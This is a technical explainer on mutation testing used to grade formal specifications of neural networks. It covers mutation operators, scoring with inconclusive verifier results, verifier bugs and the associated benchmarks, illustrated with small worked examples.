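# Mutation testing of neural network specifications

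## Neural network specifications and mutation testing

Mutation testing is a software engineering method for measuring how well a set of checks detects faults. An engineer copies a working system, changes one small thing in the copy and runs the checks on it. If the changed copy passes, either the change made no difference or the checks missed a fault. Engineers can use the same method to evaluate a neural network's specification, which is a checkable written statement of its required behaviour. If they alter the network so that it behaves wrongly and it still meets every written requirement, the specification leaves something out.

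Software engineers developed mutation testing in the 1970s to grade test data for programs. Most studies that apply it to neural networks also grade test data, and most studies that directly grade specifications deal with specifications of programs.

### What a neural network computes

A feed-forward neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. It is built as a stack of layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and bias b, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, b + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ).

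*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example of a network that computes the exact maximum of any two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three ReLU units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output unit adds the first two values and subtracts the third, and all biases are zero. On the input (3, 5), the three units give 0, 5 and 0, so the output is 5. On (5, 3), they give 2, 3 and 0, so the output is again 5.

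A second network in the same notes has the same layout but different weights. It outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger input but not equal to it, which would be hard to guess from the weights (0.33, −0.1, 1.13 and so on). Trained networks are usually like this one. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody chooses an individual weight for a reason. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the network assigns the input to the class with the largest output.

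### Specifications and verifiers

A formal specification of a network f usually consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. The network satisfies the specification if Q(f(x)) holds for every input x where P(x) holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the two kinds of property that appear most often in examples.

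One example comes from ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, whose network models an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller. The network receives five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. P is a set of intervals, one for each measurement, and Q rules out "clear of conflict".

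The other is local robustness, which is defined for an input x₀, such as a photograph, and two small numbers ε and δ. P(x) holds when x lies within ε of x₀, and Q holds when the output on x lies within δ of the output on x₀. Interest in this property grew out of the discovery that pixel changes too small for a person to see could flip an accurate network's classification. For classifiers, engineers often replace the condition on output distance with the simpler requirement that every image close enough to x₀ must get the same class as x₀.

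A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies such a property by searching for a counterexample, an input for which P holds and Q fails. It either finds one or proves that none exists. Such a proof is stronger than a test result, because a test covers only the inputs someone chose, and the region P describes normally contains infinitely many. For ReLU networks, a computer can in principle always determine whether the property holds. Each ReLU unit outputs either zero or its sum unchanged, so, as Bollig shows, the network translates into a finite formula of linear equations and inequalities, and a decision procedure exists for such formulas.

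Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, even for simple conditions on inputs and outputs. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of units at zero and units passing their sums through. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that verification techniques either handled small networks or produced only approximate bounds. An annual competition has since advanced the tools and given them common file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

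A verifier's proof is only as useful as the property it proves, and these properties are weak. A controller that advises a strong left turn whatever its inputs would be unacceptable in an aircraft, but it satisfies Property 3 because it never advises "clear of conflict". It is also perfectly robust around every point, because its output never changes. Engineers can tighten the robustness property by requiring the network to output the class that a person gave to the photograph throughout the neighbourhood. A constant classifier then fails on photographs of every class except the one it outputs. But the tightened property still covers only small regions around labelled images.

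Writing down the full correct behaviour would solve the problem, and for some functions this is easy. Bollig writes a complete formula for "the network computes the maximum" in one line, and one for sorting that is barely longer, but nobody needs a neural network for either task. For an animal classifier, the formula would have to state which arrays of pixels show a dog and which show a cat, and a person who could write that would probably have no use for the network. A specification should also cover the inputs the network will meet in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training examples. Formal specifications are therefore partial for nearly every task where networks are useful, and the practical question is how much a given specification leaves open.

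### Relations between outputs, and rules in plain language

Even when nobody knows the right output for an input, testers may be able to say how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. They call such a statement a metamorphic relation, an idea T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998. The standard example is a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but does know that sin(π − x) equals sin(x), so the program should give the same answer, up to rounding, for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, though the tester does not learn which.

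Neural networks have many metamorphic relations. If a network predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people, listing the same people in a different order should not change the prediction. If a network decides on loans, two applicants who differ only in gender should get the same decision. Both examples are Bollig's, and he expresses them as logical formulas over several inputs at once. Without special tooling, the verification format VNN-LIB cannot express properties that compare a network's outputs across arbitrary pairs of inputs. The easy way to check a metamorphic relation is therefore to run the network on many pairs and compare the outputs, but this does not prove that the relation holds for untested pairs.

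Behavioural rules in plain language are even looser. For example, a company that runs a customer-service assistant on a language model might write that the assistant must never promise a refund without a manager's approval. The rule has something like a P (a customer wants a refund) and something like a Q (the assistant makes no unapproved promise), but neither is a formula, so a person or another model has to read the conversation and decide whether the assistant broke the rule. The rule is still a specification in the sense used here, because it states required behaviour and somebody can check it, but the checker can make mistakes too.

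### Mutation testing of programs

Mutation testing began with a similar worry about tests, that a program may pass them all because they are weak rather than because it is correct. Richard Lipton sketched the idea in a student paper in 1971, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) made it known to working programmers.

Offutt, in *A Practical System for Mutation Testing*, illustrates the method with a three-line Fortran function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

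```
1   Min = I
2   IF (J .LT. I) Min = J
3   RETURN
```

The tester first confirms that the function passes its tests. A tool then makes copies of the function, called mutants, each with a single change. The rule that produces a change, such as replacing one comparison or variable with another, is a mutation operator. One mutant changes "less than" in line 2 to "greater than", another sets Min to J in line 1, and a third compares J with Min in line 2 instead of with I. The tester runs every mutant on the same tests, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's. The results for three tests are as follows.

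| Test (I, J) | Original | Line 2 uses J > I | Line 1 sets Min = J | Line 2 uses J < Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 2) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The test (3, 3) kills nothing. Adding (5, 2) kills the "greater than" mutant, but the mutant that starts from J survives because no test so far has the smaller number in first place. Adding (2, 5) kills it. No test can kill the last mutant, because Min already equals I when the function reaches line 2, so the two comparisons always agree. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) defines the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. The score here is 1 out of 2 with the first two tests and 2 out of 2 with all three. A full set of operators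 gives many more mutants. The Mothra system, which has 22 operators for Fortran, generated 44 from these three lines.

This effort can reveal faults in the original program. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives the example of a program that converts the line endings of text files, with seven tests and four mutants. The tests killed one mutant, and one of the survivors was equivalent to the original, so the score was one in three. An eighth test, a file with mixed line endings, should have killed the two non-equivalent survivors but killed only one. The other gave the same result as the original because the original was wrong on such files. One of the textbook's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

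Small artificial changes matter only if they relate to the mistakes people really make. Mutation testing rests on two assumptions about how they relate, and Jia and Harman trace both to the 1978 paper.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a program written by a competent programmer is either correct or close to a correct program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) show in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that, under this hypothesis, such a program is correct if it passes a set of tests that distinguishes it from every nearby program that behaves differently. This means that for each of those nearby programs, at least one test gives a different result. If the original program were incorrect, a correct program would be among them, and some test would give different results for the two. The original program would therefore fail that test, which contradicts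 the assumption that it passes them all.

That argument calls for tests against every nearby program, and there are far too many. The coupling effect is the assumption that test data good enough to expose all the simple errors will also expose more complex ones. This makes the work manageable, because a tester can then use only mutants that each contain one small change. *Fault-Based Testing* offers the intuition that a complex error amounts to several small changes at once, so a test that reveals one of them may also reveal the whole error, unless one change hides the effect of another. Both assumptions concern programmers and the code they write. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether anything similar holds for weights produced by training.

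### Grading the specification instead of the tests

The injected faults used above to grade test data can also grade a specification, if the specification is what has to detect them. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) does this for programs in Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes a formal specification next to the code and a verifier checks the code against it. The tool puts faults into the code and runs the verifier again. If a faulty program still verifies, the specification may have a weakness.

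The function Min shows how this can happen. Suppose its specification requires that the result be no larger than I and no larger than J. The original satisfies this. The "greater than" mutant returns 5 on (2, 5), which is larger than 2, so the verifier rejects it. Another mutant changes line 1 to Min = I − 1. It wrongly returns 1 on (2, 5), yet it meets the specification on every input, because the specification doesn't require the result to be one of the two numbers. The test (2, 5) would have caught this fault, so good tests don't show that the specification is good.

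The equivalent mutant from the table also satisfies the specification but reveals no weakness in it. *DafnyCert* (2026), a later system for Dafny programs, treats every mutant that verifies as another implementation of the same specification, then searches for an input on which the mutant and the original give different results.

One specification for Bollig's maximum network requires the output to be at least as large as each input. If the bias of the output unit is changed from 0 to 1, the network returns the maximum plus one, and a verifier will prove that it satisfies this specification for every input. The altered network would violate the complete formula for the maximum, which also requires the output to equal one of the inputs. There is no complete formula for an image classifier, so somebody has to examine what the altered network does and decide whether the specification should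 have ruled it out.

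## How faults are injected into a neural network

Engineers can inject a fault into a neural network before or after training. A post-training mutation edits the finished network directly, for example by changing a bias in Bollig's maximum network from 0 to 1. For a pre-training mutation, the engineer alters the training data or the training program and then trains a new network with it. Post-training mutants can take seconds to make, while pre-training mutants can take hours. However, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski found in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) that pre-training mutants behave more like real faults.

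Two research groups published mutation operators for neural networks in 2018. One group's framework, MuNN, had five post-training operators, which change neurons, activation functions, biases and weights, according to *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023). *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight post-training and eight pre-training operators for grading test data. The later tools described here have the same purpose, so a "kill" in the results below is by test data, not by a specification.

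### Changes to a trained network

DeepMutation++, which the DeepMutation group released in 2019, has eight post-training operators for feed-forward networks. Five of these change weights or individual neurons. The tool has nine more operators for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

Gaussian fuzzing adds random noise to a randomly chosen share of the weights. The tool replaces each chosen weight w with w(1 + ε), where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Most draws change a weight by a small percentage, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, point out two problems with the formula. If ε falls below −1, the weight changes sign, which can alter the network drastically. Clipping, on the other hand, can suppress the change. In Bollig's maximum network, every non-zero weight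 is 1 or −1, so clipping cancels any noise that would have increased a weight's magnitude.

Weight shuffle rearranges a neuron's incoming weights. Neuron effect block sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so it no longer influences the next layer. Neuron activation inverse flips the sign of a neuron's sum before the activation function, so a ReLU unit is active only when the original sum was negative. Neuron switch exchanges two neurons in the same layer, so each takes over the other's outgoing connections.

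The maximum network is small enough to show what these changes do. It outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), with one hidden unit for each term.

| Operator | Example change | Output on (3, 5) | Output on (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original network | 5 | 5 |
| Gaussian fuzzing | Second unit's outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Weight shuffle | First unit's incoming weights change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) | 7 | 3 |
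| Neuron effect block | First unit's outgoing weight becomes 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Neuron activation inverse | Second unit's sum changes sign | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron switch | Second and third units trade places | −5 | −1 |
| Layer addition | An extra ReLU follows the output | 5 | 5 |

The result depends heavily on which unit the tool picks. Switching the first and second units instead of the second and third would produce a mutant equivalent to the original, because the first two units both have an outgoing weight of 1. Inverting the first unit would produce the same network as shuffling its weights, so one of the two mutants would be redundant.

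The remaining three operators remove a layer, add an activation layer or duplicate an existing layer. They can't be applied everywhere, because each layer takes a fixed number of inputs. For example, neither layer of the maximum network can be removed, since the hidden layer turns two numbers into three and the output layer turns three into one. An extra ReLU can be added after the output, which produces the mutant in the last row of the table. This mutant gives the right answer when at least one input is zero or positive, but returns 0 when both are negative.

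Layer removal produces no useful mutants on some networks. Kim and colleagues found that it could remove only dropout layers from their digit classifier. These layers switch off random units during training and have no effect afterwards, so all the resulting mutants made the same predictions as the original.

The 2018 version of DeepMutation also had an operator that removes the activation functions from a whole layer. Removing them from the hidden layer of the maximum network would change the output to (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − (−x₂) = x₁ + x₂, the sum of the inputs instead of their maximum.

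Kim and colleagues' tool, MuFF, has two gentler operators. Weight Inhibitor picks a share ρ of all the weights at random and multiplies each by 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Neuron Inhibitor picks a share of the neurons and scales only their outgoing weights in the same way. Neither operator can flip a weight's sign or increase its magnitude, so neither needs clipping. With λ at 0.1, Neuron Inhibitor can produce the Gaussian fuzzing mutant in the table, and with λ at 1 it blocks the chosen neurons completely.

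### Changes before training

A pre-training operator changes the training data or the training program, and the training algorithm then sets the weights. DeepMutation has eight such operators. Five duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to training data, and three change the training program by removing a layer, adding a layer or removing activation functions. Ma and colleagues chose the operators to represent problems that could occur in practice, but did not derive them from records of faults.

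Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived the mutation operators in *DeepCrime* from real faults. They started from three earlier studies of faults in deep-learning systems, which drew on developers' questions on Stack Overflow, issues on GitHub and interviews. Two of the researchers read the underlying reports, discarded faults that crash the program because any test would catch them, and wrote an operator for each remaining fault they could imitate. This produced 35 operators, with 27 from the first study, 5 from the second and 3 from the third. The DeepCrime tool implements 24 of them. Most of the other 11 add, remove or reshape layers, which forces further changes elsewhere in the network and can make it crash.

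Five of the implemented operators damage the training data:

- Changing labels gives a chosen share of the examples in one class a wrong label. By default, the tool picks the most common class.
- Removing data deletes the same share of examples from every class.
- Unbalancing the data deletes examples only from classes that are already rarer than average.
- Making classes overlap copies examples from one large class and labels the copies as another, so the network sees nearly identical inputs with different labels.
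- Adding noise disturbs the inputs themselves, in proportion to how much they normally vary.

Most of the other operators change the training program. One lowers the learning rate, which controls how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step. If the rate is too low, training may end before the network has learned enough. Another changes the number of passes through the data. A third replaces the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong an output is, so the training optimises for something else. Three operators add, replace or remove a layer's activation function. The rest alter the initial weights, the biases, the optimisation method, the size of the data batches, the use of validation data, or regularisation, a group of techniques that make the network less likely to memorise its examples.

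DeepCrime injects faults by editing the Python code that builds and trains the network. To change the number of passes over the training data, for instance, it replaces one number in the call that starts training. The edit is as small as a mutation of an ordinary program, but after retraining, every weight in the network may be different.

### Why each mutant needs several training runs

A network's initial weights are random, and so are some of the training steps that follow, such as dropout. Two networks trained with identical code on identical data can therefore give different outputs for some inputs. If an engineer deletes a tenth of the data, retrains once and sees a different output, the cause may be the missing data or the different initial weights.

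Kim and colleagues removed a layer from each of 20 separately trained digit classifiers. On 0.99% of the training images, some of the resulting classifiers were correct and others weren't. Removing the layer changed no predictions, so this disagreement came from the training alone.

DeepCrime accounts for randomness in training by training the original 20 times and the mutated version 20 times, then comparing the two sets of accuracies with a statistical test. One "mutant" is therefore a group of 20 networks. In 2018, Ma and colleagues had instead fixed the random seeds and trained on a single processor thread, so that the same data would always produce the same network. Their method doesn't show whether the mutation would have had the same effect from a different starting point.

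Making mutants after training avoids the randomness of retraining, but choosing weights or neurons at random still makes the results vary. Kim and colleagues applied each DeepMutation++ operator 20 times to a single trained digit classifier. Results differed among the 20 mutants on 0.28% of the training images for Gaussian fuzzing, 33.07% for neuron effect block, 67.11% for weight shuffle and 99.97% for neuron activation inverse. For most operators, a single mutant is therefore a poor guide to the operator's effect. MuFF makes one mutant from each of 20 trained originals. It accepts the group if the standard error of the mutants' average performance is below 5% of the mean. Otherwise, it makes 20 more and checks again, up to a limit of 100.

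### How strong to make the change

Most operators have a setting for the strength of the change. In DeepMutation++, the main setting is the share of weights or neurons that the operator alters. Ma and colleagues used 1% in their original experiments.

If the ratio is too low, the mutant may behave exactly like the original on all the available data, so it looks equivalent and the tester learns nothing from its survival. If the ratio is too high, the mutant gets so many inputs wrong that almost any test kills it. Testers call such a mutant trivial. It raises the mutation score of a poor test set as much as a good one's.

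DeepMutation++ tries to remove trivial mutants with two filters. The first discards mutants whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's. If the original classifies 97% of images correctly, for example, a mutant must reach about 87.3%. The second discards mutants that more than 20% of test inputs kill. These filters are hard to tune. Kim and colleagues note that a badly chosen accuracy threshold may reject every mutant, or leave only mutants that can't be distinguished from the original.

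DeepCrime searches for a suitable mutation strength. For a setting on a scale, such as the share of data to delete, it first tries the strongest value. If the training data can kill that mutant, the tool tries the midpoint of the range. If the midpoint mutant is also killed, the search continues in the weaker half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the stronger half. The tool repeats this until the remaining range is narrower than a chosen limit, which is 5 percentage points in most of the data experiments. For a setting without a scale, such as the choice of loss function, it tries every option on a list.

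One test system was a network that steers a simulated car. Changing 18.75% of the labels in one group of its training examples produced a mutant that was extremely hard to kill. (A search that starts at 100% can reach this value through 50%, 25% and 12.5%.) Of the network's 40 killable mutants, 37 were redundant, mostly because inputs that killed the hard-to-kill mutant tended to kill them too. Without that mutant, 7 would have been redundant.

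Humbatova and colleagues tried 670 settings on five systems, which required 13,400 training runs for the mutants. Most operators produced mutants that were not trivial but that the training data could still kill. Two exceptions were disabling the validation data and changing the dropout rate, which never made a detectable difference. At the other extreme, a new loss function was the easiest change to detect in four of the five systems. Extreme settings, such as deleting 99% of the data or training for a single pass, often gave redundant mutants.

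MuFF also uses a binary search, but treats an unstable group of mutants as a sign that the change is too strong. To see whether this helps, Kim and colleagues measured how far the mutation score falls when the test set is weakened by removing the inputs on which the classifier was least confident. On the digit classifier, the score from neuron activation inverse was only 1.14% lower with the weakened set, so its mutants hardly distinguished the two test sets. The score from Neuron Inhibitor fell by 100%, because the weakened set killed none of its mutants. Averaged over four systems, MuFF's drop was 60 percentage points larger than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points larger than DeepCrime's. Likewise, a mutant that every specification kills can't separate a strict specification from a loose one.

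### What the mutants cost

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the total time the two approaches took on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. On the same test inputs, mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, over 150 times as long. They used only one small network because the comparison took so much computing time.

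Kim and colleagues measured only the time to make a mutant, on four systems. It averaged 23 seconds for DeepMutation++, 339 seconds for MuFF and 20,545 seconds, or nearly six hours, for DeepCrime. MuFF is slower than DeepMutation++ because it searches for a good setting and checks stability, which DeepMutation++ doesn't do.

Running the mutants can also take a lot of computing time. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites an experiment in which DeepMutation produced nearly 5,000 mutants from three networks. Running each mutant on 10,000 test inputs took about 50 million executions and roughly three weeks on a high-performance server.

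Much of this work is repeated, because a mutation that changes only the fourth layer, for example, leaves the results of the first three the same as in the original. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents Mure, a tool that avoids recomputing these layers. Mure groups the mutants by the earlier layers whose results they can share. It then runs the original once for each group, stores those layers' outputs for every test input, and feeds them into shortened mutants that begin at the first changed layer. In some networks a late layer also receives values directly from an early one, so Mure first maps which layers depend on which and stores every output that the shortened mutants will need.

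Ghanbari and colleagues prove that Mure gives the same results as running every mutant in full, so the mutation score does not change. Over 15 networks, Mure reduced computation by 44.54% on average. The saving shrinks as each mutation affects more neurons, because the changes are then more likely to reach an early layer, but it was still above 20% when 5% of the neurons changed. Two competing methods saved 63.59% and 88.97% on average but introduced errors into the score. Mure saves little on pre-training mutants, because retraining normally changes the first layers too.

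Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, tested two ways of reducing the number of mutants on eight small classifiers. The first groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group as a whole. This made the analysis 69.77% faster but changed the mutation score by −26.84% on average. The second mutates neurons one at a time, groups similar mutants, runs one from each group and assigns its result to the rest. This was 35.31% faster, with an average error of 1.96%.

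An error of that size may be acceptable to someone who only needs the mutation score. It is more of a problem for someone looking for gaps in a specification, because they could miss a surviving mutant that reveals a gap if the representative of its group was killed.

For pre-training mutants, the largest saving comes from training fewer of them. Ahmed and Makedonski used three collections of real faults to find operator settings that often produced mutants both hard to kill and similar to the real faults. They kept a family of settings if at least a quarter of its mutants scored at or above the median on both counts. On a fourth collection, this selection cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, and raised the share that was good on both counts from 22.1% to 26.6%. These settings were chosen for grading test data and may not suit grading a specification.

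### Adapting the operators to a stated property

Every tool described above evaluates a mutant by its outputs on data, usually by measuring its accuracy. An engineer who wants mutants that violate a formal property would have to check each mutant against that property instead.

An engineer looking for gaps in a specification would reconsider the accuracy filters first. Blocking every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier makes the output depend only on the final layer's biases, so the network gives every image the same class. Its accuracy drops to roughly 10%, and DeepMutation++ discards it as trivial. But the network satisfies local robustness around every image, so the engineer should keep it.

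A mutant can also violate a property without any change in accuracy, if the violation occurs only on a small set of inputs missing from the training data. DeepCrime would treat this mutant as probably equivalent to the original network, but a verifier could still find the violation.

Changing the criterion would not be enough to adapt binary search, because the search relies on a stronger change having a stronger effect. That is reasonable for accuracy but can be false for a property. Blocking a few neurons may make a classifier less robust around some image, while blocking all of them makes it perfectly robust. DeepCrime's procedure tries the strongest setting first, so here it would wrongly classify the operator as unable to produce a violation. Testing several strengths across the range would be safer, although each test would require a run of the verifier.

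Whether a change shrinks or enlarges the weights also matters. If MuFF's Weight Inhibitor reduces all the weights in the final layer by a tenth, the difference between any two outputs also shrinks by a tenth, so a network that satisfied the distance version of local robustness will still satisfy it. An engineer trying to violate that property would do better to enlarge the weights, which the inhibitors cannot do.

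A pre-training operator can target a property more directly by damaging only the relevant data. To target Property 3 of ACAS Xu, for example, an engineer could give the label "clear of conflict" to the training examples in which an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, then retrain the network. DeepMutation has local versions of its data operators, which affect only one type of example. The retrained network might not learn the forbidden advice, so the engineer would still have to run the verifier to find out whether the mutant violates the property.

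## When a specification kills a mutant

A specification kills a mutant if the original network satisfies the specification and the mutant does not. A network satisfies a formal property if it meets condition Q on every input that condition P allows, so a single allowed input on which the mutant violates Q is enough for a kill.

Suppose the specification requires the output of Bollig's maximum network to be at least as large as each input. The original network satisfies this requirement, but five of the six mutants in the previous section's table violate it on (3, 5) or (5, 3). The Gaussian fuzzing mutant, for instance, returns 4.5 on (3, 5). The mutant with an extra ReLU survives. It returns 0 instead of −3 on (−3, −5), but 0 is still larger than both inputs. The mutation score is therefore 5 out of 6. If P allowed only inputs of zero or more, the extra ReLU would never change the output.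 That mutant would then be equivalent to the original, and the score would be 5 out of 5.

A mutant's verdict is uninformative if the original network fails the specification. Bollig's trained network, for example, violates the requirement because it returns 92.79 on (4, 93). A mutant that lowers this output also violates the requirement, but that is no evidence that the specification can detect the mutation. A mutation can also remove a violation. Adding 1 to the output bias raises the result on (4, 93) to 93.79, which is large enough.

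The same problem arises if the verifier runs out of time on the original, because the engineer then doesn't know whether the original also has violations. The engineer can run a mutant's counterexample through the original. If the output is acceptable, the mutation introduced a violation at that input, though the original may still fail elsewhere. The engineer can also shrink the input region until the verifier can prove that the original meets the specification, but this weakens the specification, so it may kill fewer mutants.

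### Proved, violated or unknown

In the VNN-LIB format, a property file describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for. The verifier returns "sat" if it finds one and "unsat" if it proves that none exists. If it runs out of time or memory, crashes or gives up, the verdict is unknown. Once the engineer has a proof for the original, "sat" for a mutant means a kill and "unsat" means a survivor. An unknown verdict doesn't show whether the mutant was killed or survived, so the mutation score becomes an interval.

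Suppose a verifier checks 100 non-equivalent mutants. It finds that 70 violate the specification, proves that 18 satisfy it and times out on 12. The mutation score is then between 70%, if all 12 satisfy the specification, and 82%, if all 12 violate it. In general, with k kills, u unknown verdicts and n non-equivalent mutants, the score lies between k/n and (k + u)/n.

Leaving out the 12 unknown mutants would give a score of 70 out of 88, or 79.5%, but this assumes that the same proportion of them would be killed as of the rest, which is probably false. *SoundnessBench* (2024) explains that verifiers often begin with a quick search for counterexamples and start the more computationally intensive work only if it fails. Mutants with obvious violations are therefore resolved early, so those still open when time runs out may include more survivors than average. The true score may well be nearer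 70% than 82%.

A longer time limit narrows the interval but takes more computing time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a six-hour cap per benchmark, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. Checking 100 mutants against a single property would take the same six hours.

Unknown verdicts can also outnumber all the others. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code, allowing 900 seconds per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive. ESBMC, one of the tools that made no mistakes, settled only 162 problems. If the same share of mutants were left undecided, the interval for the mutation score would be 82 percentage points wide. These tools analyse program code, so verifiers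 that specialise in networks may settle more.

Verifiers can now also give formal verdicts on relations between outputs. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, can express these relations, and Ladner and colleagues report that the competing tools could handle most of the benchmarks written in it. An engineer who instead checks a relation on sampled pairs can find violations that the mutation introduced, but if none of the pairs violates the relation, the verdict on the mutant remains unknown.

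### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can have bugs. If it reports a false counterexample, a mutant that should survive is counted as killed, which raises the score and can hide a gap in the specification. If it reports a false proof, a mutant that should be killed survives, and the engineer looks for a gap that doesn't exist. A false proof for the original network is worse, because it undermines the comparison with every mutant.

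In the experiment with eight software verifiers, 225 of the 1,018 definite verdicts were wrong, or about 22%. Wrong verdicts made up only 3% of the total because many verdicts were inconclusive. CBMC gave 492 definite verdicts, more than any other tool, and wrongly classified a safe program as unsafe in 121 of them. In a mutation experiment, errors of this kind would produce false kills.

Specialised network verifiers make mistakes too. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) reports that in the 2021 competition, several of them disagreed about the same network and property or gave incorrect counterexamples. If two verifiers disagree, one of them must be claiming a counterexample, so the engineer can run the network on that input. If the input violates the property, the other verifier's proof is wrong; otherwise, the counterexample is wrong. The DelBugV tool then helps developers find the bug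 by simplifying the network for as long as the error persists. It reduced network size by 96.8% on average.

An engineer can check a kill with little computation by running the counterexample through the mutant. A survivor can't be checked this way, because no single input can confirm a proof that the mutant meets the specification on all inputs.

Even the check on a kill can be ambiguous when the output is very close to the limit, because different programs may round numbers differently. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, since loosening the limits changes the property. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions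 for a counterexample only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot refute another tool's proof. Someone computing a mutation score could reasonably count such a mutant as unknown.

In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) looked for bugs in verifiers by mutating both a small digit classifier and a local robustness property. They mutated the network with five operators from earlier work, including Gaussian fuzzing and neuron switch. In the property, they added to, subtracted from, removed or swapped constants, for example by raising the permitted input distance ε from 0.1 to 0.15. They ran three verifiers (Marabou, ERAN and Neurify) on each combination of network and property, and treated a crash or a verdict that differed from the others as a bug.

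DeepGalaxy found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one. DeepGalaxy tests the verifiers, using each mutated network only as a new test input. It finds errors only where the verifiers disagree, so it cannot detect an error that all three share.

Later benchmarks avoid this weakness by using problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Its developers trained each network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that a quick search is unlikely to find them. A verifier that claims to have proved a property with a planted counterexample is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues included a version of the benchmark in the 2025 competition. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and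 colleagues, 2026) constructs problems whose correct robustness verdict can be derived mathematically, and uses them to evaluate five verifiers.

For most competition problems, however, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. To discourage guessing, the organisers deduct 150 points for a verdict found to be wrong. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and a verdict of "unknown" earns none.

A verifier's result can also be correct for the mathematical network but not for the deployed one. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary mutation operators are unlikely to produce such networks, but a mutant that barely satisfies a property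 in exact arithmetic may violate it on a particular machine.

### Mutation testing against a fixed property

The definition of a kill used here resembles one from the testing of control software. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a set of tests exercises a system with respect to one safety property, φ. A set of tests φ-kills a mutant only if it contains a test on which the original satisfies φ and the mutant violates it. Suppose φ requires a simulated car to stay below its speed limit, and a fault makes the car go slightly faster but still below the limit. A test that reveals this difference in output kills the mutant in the ordinary sense but does not φ-kill it.

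They tried this on two models in Simulink, a tool for designing and simulating control systems as block diagrams. One model controls a car's automatic transmission. Its property requires the vehicle to stay at or below 120 miles per hour and the engine at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The other controls an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that pitch its nose up or down. Its property requires the elevator to settle close to the commanded position within a set time after the pilot's command passes a threshold.

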